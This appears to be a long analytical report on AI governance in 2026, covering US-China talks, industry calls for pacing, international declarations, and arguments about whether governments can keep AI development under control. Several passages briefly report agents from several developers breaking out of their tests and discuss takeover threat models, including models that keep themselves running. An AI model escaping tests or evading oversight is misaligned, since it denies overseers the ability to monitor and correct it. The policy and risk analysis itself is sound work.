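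In each case people saw a rival's achievement, knew little about what lay behind it, and assumed the worst. The missile gap suggests that seeing more can help, since the photographs were more reassuring than the satellite's radio signal. The response also depends on whose achievement it is. Mythos was an American model, and Axios reported that it jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. A Chinese model with the same abilities would probably have led to louder calls to speed up.

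The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during 2026. Their discussions in Beijing in May led to no signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, after a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to keep the technology under human control.

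The incident channel is promising because it would carry news of danger instead of details about each side's progress. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if something goes badly wrong with one of its models. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Reporting an incident also reveals something about what the model could do, so each side will be tempted to delay an alert.

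### The dispute over pacing

The public argument about pacing began on 28 July 2026, when staff at frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. Willison later counted 1,324 names, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

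The statement asked for an ability to slow down but didn't specify when to use it, which made it easy to support. OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a company statement saying that AI might one day speed up frontier model development so much that the world would have to pace it.

In early September, the main drafters of three state AI safety laws published a letter, posted on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They called the summer's incidents a warning shot and urged developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

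About a week later, Amodei went further and argued that the time had come, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also made him worry that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

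Amodei also explained why a slowdown made sense in 2026 but not in 2023, when a well-known open letter asked for one. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models can do both, and an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument implies that extra time becomes useful only once the danger is close, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to act early.

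The proposal had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depended on other companies and governments.

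Karpf noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call, and Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. But ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington, and Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Both sides could cite the voluntary White House accord at the end of September in support of their positions. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". According to Basu, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

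Amodei set out principles for a law in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan would let the government block training or releases, and would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

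The time horizon now doubles about every 110 days. If each generation of models brings one doubling, and a company makes no progress during that wait, the doubling time would rise to between 170 and 200 days. The 4.4 doublings in the earlier example would then take 25 to 29 months instead of 16. The actual delay would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

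By the same calculation, an American company that waited 60 to 90 days per generation would lose a six-month lead after two or three generations if its Chinese competitor didn't wait. Amodei therefore combined pacing with continued export controls and cooperation with China on safety. The last two are hard to pursue together because the controls are one of China's main grievances.

On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. They concluded that the companies don't trust themselves, "or each other", to control what they are building in an unregulated race. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules to serve itself. The charge has some basis, since companies that help write a law can shape it. But Sacks's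 September advice to slow down voluntarily doesn't solve the problem VandeHei and Allen described, because a company that can't trust its rivals has little reason to slow down first.

### International declarations

Other governments and the UN secretary-general also made proposals in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes the French proposal, Al Jazeera reported the secretary-general's, and the British prime minister's office published its own.

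| Proposal | Supporters so far | What it would do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common risk limits; the US, China, Google and Meta |
| UN framework, 23 November | Proposed by António Guterres | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | An agreed text; Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier |
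| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Proposed by Andy Burnham for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | An agreed text |

The Paris Call is the only one of these that anyone has signed, and its signatories can decide when testing is appropriate. The shared alerts could still be useful. If one developer had warned the others in spring 2026 that its agents were breaking out of tests, the other developers might have searched their own records months sooner.

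The Manchester Compact has a better chance of involving both the United States and China, because both belong to the G20. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, which could delay that law while other countries wait for each other to act. The UN's deadline is soon by diplomatic standards, but AI's time horizon will grow tenfold before then if METR's November pace continues.

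### Plan A

In July, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, a much more ambitious proposal for an arms control deal between the United States and China. The two countries would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. The deal would begin as a crude, hurried agreement as public anxiety grows and develop into a lasting system.

Cotra explains that the main mechanism is "total research transparency". Everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and can run any experiment that a researcher can run. If a country dislikes what it finds, the two sides discuss it and may agree to ban it. The exceptions include customers' data and the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Nobody, including the researchers, could copy the weights.

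Cotra thinks this would make AI much easier to govern. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts about a company will matter. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check whether anyone was using it. Researchers at competing companies would make particularly good inspectors, since they have the expertise and a strong incentive to catch cheating. Companies would also find it much harder to give an AI a secret loyalty to their owners.

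In the race model, openness is less dangerous when the competitors are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that teams who trust each other can agree to be safer than competition alone would allow. A deal like *Plan A* is meant to create that trust, but sharing all research would also bring the two countries' capabilities close together. If the deal then collapsed, they would be evenly matched, hostile and fully informed about each other. In the model, the winner takes almost no precautions under those conditions.

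Cotra doubts that full transparency is politically realistic. It would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system of outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop. Outsiders would then find it harder to know whether they could trust an AI system. But an auditor can examine a company's methods without passing them on to its competitors, so a breakdown in relations would be less dangerous than under *Plan A*.

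## Whether control stays feasible when progress is gradual

Every proposal for restraining AI, from *Plan A* to the bills in Congress, assumes that governments will still be able to enforce it once they agree it is needed. Gradual progress gives governments more time to agree, but it also gives people more time to become dependent on AI and the technology more time to spread beyond governments' reach. Whether the extra time helps depends on whether governments agree before that dependence and spread make enforcement infeasible.

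### Correcting errors while they are small

The most familiar reason for optimism is that people learn from mistakes. The argument has four premises:

1. Weaker AI systems fail in the same ways as the stronger ones that follow.
2. People notice these failures while the damage is still small.
3. They find a remedy that also works on stronger systems.
4. They apply it before the stronger systems arrive.

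If all four are true, developers will have met and fixed every kind of failure before it can do serious harm.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Agents from several developers left their tests in similar ways, so one company's failure was evidence about the others, and the damage was small. But OpenAI took about two months to notice that anything was wrong, which is more than half the time AI's time horizon takes to double, and its first fix failed within days.

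A remedy that works today may also stop working later. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, started an online discussion with *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). One reader pointed out that people can probably control AI of roughly human ability with rewards, punishments, trade and laws, much as they control each other. These methods may fail on AI that is far more capable than people, and years of success with them could persuade officials that they had solved the problem. As of 2026, this worry is untested because no model is better than people in virtually every field.

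### Slow spread and resilience

Another argument is that institutions will have time to adapt because people take up new technology slowly. The best-known version is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide AI progress into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

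| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Testing in the real world; knowledge that organisations never write down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Habits and existing ways of working |
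| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | The need to reorganise firms and change norms and laws |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use, that this use will spread over decades, and that institutions can adapt in that time. People could then stay in control even if AI methods improved very quickly.

Their main historical example of slow adoption is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

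The economic evidence from 2026 mostly fits this picture, with small changes in employment and no clear effect on national productivity. People who expect very powerful AI can also expect it to spread slowly. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them in under three years, and a 50% chance that this will take under ten.

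However, control depends more on the fastest users than on the average one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the most important of these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals.

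METR's assessment of Anthropic strongly supports this reply, because AI spread through the company's research within months. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company's internal use still counts as use, but they would then have to give up the claim that use always spreads slowly. They may have been right to expect that automation of AI research would increase gradually, but a gradual increase that doubles the pace of progress in about a year leaves institutions much less time to adapt than electricity did.

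Criminals can also adopt AI quickly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the same institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

They think control can stay feasible if governments invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For cybersecurity, this includes paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems with AI. Defenders have already coped for years with something similar, freely available software that finds flaws far faster than any person can. For biological weapons, resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

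Resilience had some success in 2026, when Hugging Face's AI-based defences helped it detect the intruders. But finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cited a review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, the maintainers had fixed about 4%.

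Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little for resilience so far. Resilience requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, and they think the US government is bad at such cooperation. This weakens their case, which assumes that institutions will use the time they get. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan was more optimistic about readiness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

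In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, because they think human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. According to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. The tie is consistent with the prediction. If AI pulls clearly ahead in the next few rounds, the prediction will have failed, weakening the case that people with AI tools can always keep up.

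### Do elites respond to visible threats?

Muehlhauser asked whether the elites who run governments and companies would handle advanced AI well without special efforts by outsiders. He set out a hopeful argument and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this argument, visible signs will probably precede advanced AI, because performance in most areas of AI improves smoothly. If they do, elites will probably take safety measures, and if elites take those measures, things will turn out fine.

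The conclusion could be doubtful even if each of the three steps is likely. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be only a 51% chance that all three were true.

Muehlhauser didn't endorse the argument. He put the chance that no visible signs would come first at more than 10%, and he expected the safety measures to be insufficient. He also thought elites often fail despite plenty of warning, citing the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, he answered the original question with "probably not".

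History provides evidence for both sides. Governments have paid to track dangerous asteroids, and states have built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons but used only two in war. But one commenter noted that Congress had done little to protect the power grid from solar storms, despite a scientific consensus about the danger. Another said that governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer because replacing them was cheap, but have struggled to cut carbon dioxide because that costs far more and the harm arrives slowly.

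This comparison suggests that visibility matters less than how much a response would cost. Restraining AI might have been fairly cheap when the industry was small. By late 2026, developers had committed so much money to future growth that a halt would cost some powerful people a lot of money.

Visible signs appeared in 2026, as expected. There were hearings, an industry accord and three major proposals in Congress, but no new federal law, which supports the claim that elites respond only in part. Nobody can yet say whether the eventual measures will be good enough.

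### Harmless steps and growing dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI rebels and no single step looks dangerous. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

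If AI does the work more cheaply, employers and governments no longer need people to do it. Workers can no longer use strikes as leverage, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. Firms and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and might eventually struggle to survive.

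They compare states that depend on AI to states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. But Norway, which discovered large oil fields in 1969, is still a democracy. It already had strong institutions when the money arrived, which suggests that dependence on AI would be less dangerous in countries that build safeguards first.

People might not notice that they are losing control, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case where incomes rise while people's share of economic and political influence falls. Suppose people handed over 5% of their remaining decisions to AI each year. Each year's change would look small, but after 20 years people would be making only 36% of the decisions they make now. In the more extreme case, "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people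 for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Checks and balances may not prevent a gradual loss of control. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Attempts to protect people can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on the state while it stops depending on them.

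Ordinary statistics on jobs and output wouldn't show most of this, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest new ones, including AI's share of the economy (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

In 2026 the wider economy still depended on human work. Dependence on AI was clearest at the companies developing it, where it wrote most of the code. A developer that went back to human programmers would quickly fall behind its rivals, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

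Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The theory describes a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but people have usually argued about new technologies, organised and sometimes refused them. People also react to what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail soon can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of extremely powerful AI could similarly cause a major social conflict before the AI exists.

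The resignations, lawsuits and employees' petition of 2026 fit Jedlička's account better than one of passive decline. But opposition can fail, and political mobilisation doesn't always slow a technology. Jedlička notes that the Manhattan Project's success in building the first nuclear weapons led to much more government spending on military science. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore better read as a description of what happens without effective opposition than as a forecast.

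### When failures become normal

Gradual progress produces many minor failures. The Lemoine effect could weaken control by leading people to take each harmless failure as evidence of safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets showed heat damage on several flights. Each shuttle returned safely, so engineers and managers came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

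A run of harmless incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose officials think a certain kind of AI incident is equally likely to be always harmless or to carry a 2% chance of disaster each time. If the incidents are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them without a disaster is 82% even if this kind of incident is dangerous (0.98¹⁰). After ten harmless incidents, officials should still put the chance that this kind is dangerous at 45%, down from 50%. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but the tenth incident may involve a much more capable model than the first.

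OpenAI's mistake in July, when it treated a warning as an ordinary fault, was partly of this kind. Politicians became more interested with each new disclosure, but they could lose interest once incidents are routine. Laws that require reports will help governments see more failures, but readers could learn to ignore those failures if they see only a yearly total with no information about severity.

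### The restraint that governments might lose

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI examines whether governments could still stop the most dangerous AI development if they eventually agreed that they must. The paper assumes a system of restraint that draws on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

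Under this system, states ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check that nobody there is breaking the limit, and track newly made chips. They also restrict research that would let people build powerful AI with less computing power. Each state verifies that the others comply. People can keep using existing models, provided none of them is catastrophically dangerous.

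Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Someone finds ways to defeat chip monitoring | Existing chips spread out of sight; chip production spreads | |
| The training limit stops working | | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need less training |
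| Dangerous models exist | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can keep itself running |
| Restraint becomes politically unrealistic | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states won't punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states, or the US and China go to war | |

The almost irreversible changes all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and can't reliably take back. Three of the four reversible changes are political. Public opinion, for example, can recover after a bad year. Governments are tempted to wait for public opinion and diplomacy to improve before they act, but researchers will still know any efficient algorithms they discover in the meantime.

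The system limits training because training is much easier to detect than running a trained model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The best models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit internet connection.

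Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because training leaves many copies on many chips, and no known method lets a government prove to a rival that it has destroyed them all. Once such a model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters that could run it.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The METR assessment published in November is worrying on this definition, because if AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, the company's internal models may already count as substantial help. Restraining training alone would then be too late for those models, though it could still prevent more dangerous ones.

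### How a computing limit wears away

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. According to the estimates Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs R operations to train today, the legal limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the limit stops working after

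t = log(R / L) / log(g) years

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations and governments set the limit a hundred times lower, at 10^25. Suppose also that one consumer graphics card performs 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until a dangerous model fits under the limit | Limit needed after two years to keep the hundredfold margin | Time until one card could train the model in a year |
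|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11.5 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 10^23 | 5.5 years |
| 60 times | 13 months | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3.1 years |

After two years at the fastest rate, a government that wanted to keep its hundredfold margin would have to ban training that a hobbyist could do on one card. A real card would probably run out of memory, so the dates in the last column are likely too early. But the limit fails long before those dates, because small companies have many cards.

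Lowering the starting limit to 10^23 operations would double the times in the second column, but it would also outlaw training a model like GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations and dates from 2020.

Restricting research helps more. If restrictions held the yearly fall to a factor of two, the original limit would last 6.6 years. This is why Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. They would be hard to enforce if AI could do the research, because inspectors can interview human scientists but would have to look for AI researchers on every suitable computer. The limit itself might also slow research, since researchers often need large experiments to learn which methods work.

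### Points of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people could pass the point of no return years before AI holds any political power. In one of his examples, a slow takeoff, AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development, even though safety research has fallen behind. People would still hold every office but could no longer change course.

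Kokotajlo adds that influence might disappear over several years instead of on one day, which fits Barnett's list well. A government could lose track of some chips one year and the training limit could weaken the next. Restraint would become harder with each loss before it became impossible.

Barnett concludes that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to tell whether a model could start a chain of increasingly dangerous successors. He therefore recommends acting before the evidence is clear.

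Taken alone, this conclusion is too broad. If no sign can show that the danger is near, the same argument would have justified restrictions ten years ago and would justify them ten years from now. Governments can also estimate the number of chips outside large data centres and measure how quickly training becomes cheaper, and they could set thresholds for both that would trigger restrictions. These figures would show whether the point of no return was getting closer, though not exactly where it was.

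Barnett's recommendations are more modest than the argument might suggest, and none of them would halt AI development. Governments would locate AI chips, require new chips to report their location and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. They would also fund research on monitoring and start exchanging information with rivals.

### The cost of acting early

Supporters of early action mostly want governments to have the option of restraining AI development later. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that anyone who accepts that survival could depend on slowing down needs some plan for doing so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes further, describing four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finding the risk acceptable only if humanity builds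 an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict development.

A simple calculation shows why preparation can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Preparing is worth its cost whenever

chance that restraint is needed × increase in the chance that it works × harm prevented > cost of preparing

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that restraint will be needed, preparation makes it ten percentage points more likely to work, and the harm if it fails equals one year of world output (roughly $110 trillion). Preparation would then be worth up to $11 billion, about a thousand times the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

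Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that some of the harm from restrictions isn't financial, since a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

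Their 2026 essay uses encryption as a cautionary example. The US government once treated encryption software as a weapon, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have done more harm than they prevented.

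Kapoor and Narayanan are most suspicious of measures that act on predicted harm, burden people who haven't caused it, and bypass normal lawmaking. A ban on large training runs does the first two, but it need not bypass normal lawmaking, since legislatures could approve it like any other law or treaty.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and they see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI. Barnett considers chips a bottleneck because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Chips do limit who can train the most advanced models, but not who can run a model that is already available. If models that anyone can download are only months behind the best, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, controls on access would delay the spread of new capabilities by months. A limit on training might delay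 it by years, provided the limit covered every country that could exceed it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a compromise in which governments build a regulator now, with expert staff, access to information and rules it can update quickly, and decide later how much to restrict AI. Governments that act too early may write bad rules, while those that wait may not have time to build a competent regulator.

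People on both sides could accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They disagree with Barnett about who should have the technology. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition and more open models, so that no single failure affects everyone. A government can't fully do both, and it could lift a restriction on sales much more easily than it could recall open models.

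### Who enforces the limits

Any institution able to stop dangerous AI development would have enormous power. Under Barnett's system, officials would inspect data centres, decide which research is legal and interview scientists about their work. In extreme cases, states might use military force against a country that broke the rules. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes the same trade-off, in which government control could reduce the number of groups with extremely dangerous AI but concentrate power in the government.

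*Gradual Disempowerment* gives another reason to worry. If people give a state the power to protect them from AI, they depend more on its good intentions, while the AI it controls makes the state less dependent on them. A government that banned advanced models for everyone else but kept one for its police and army would be more dangerous than several competing companies.

Mutual inspection would reduce this danger somewhat. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. If rival states had to inspect each other's data centres, neither could easily keep a secret model, and this wouldn't require a world government. Inspection wouldn't stop both governments from using permitted AI against their own citizens, so each country would still need courts and legislatures that could overrule the inspectors.

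Carlsmith supports preparing for restraint but lists other ways it could backfire. Democracies might fall behind authoritarian states that ignore the limits. A badly designed rule could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. These harms could outweigh the benefits of the options actually available, even if the risk from AI remained substantial.

A pause could also make later progress less gradual. Suppose a ban stops large training runs for two years, while each year algorithms become three times as efficient and the world's stock of chips doubles. When the ban ended, developers could use 36 times as much effective computing as before (3² × 2²). They might make two years of progress in one step, without the intermediate models that would have revealed problems. Governments could shrink this jump by restricting chip production and research during the pause, or by raising the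 limit on training runs slowly afterwards, but either would require them to keep their new powers longer.
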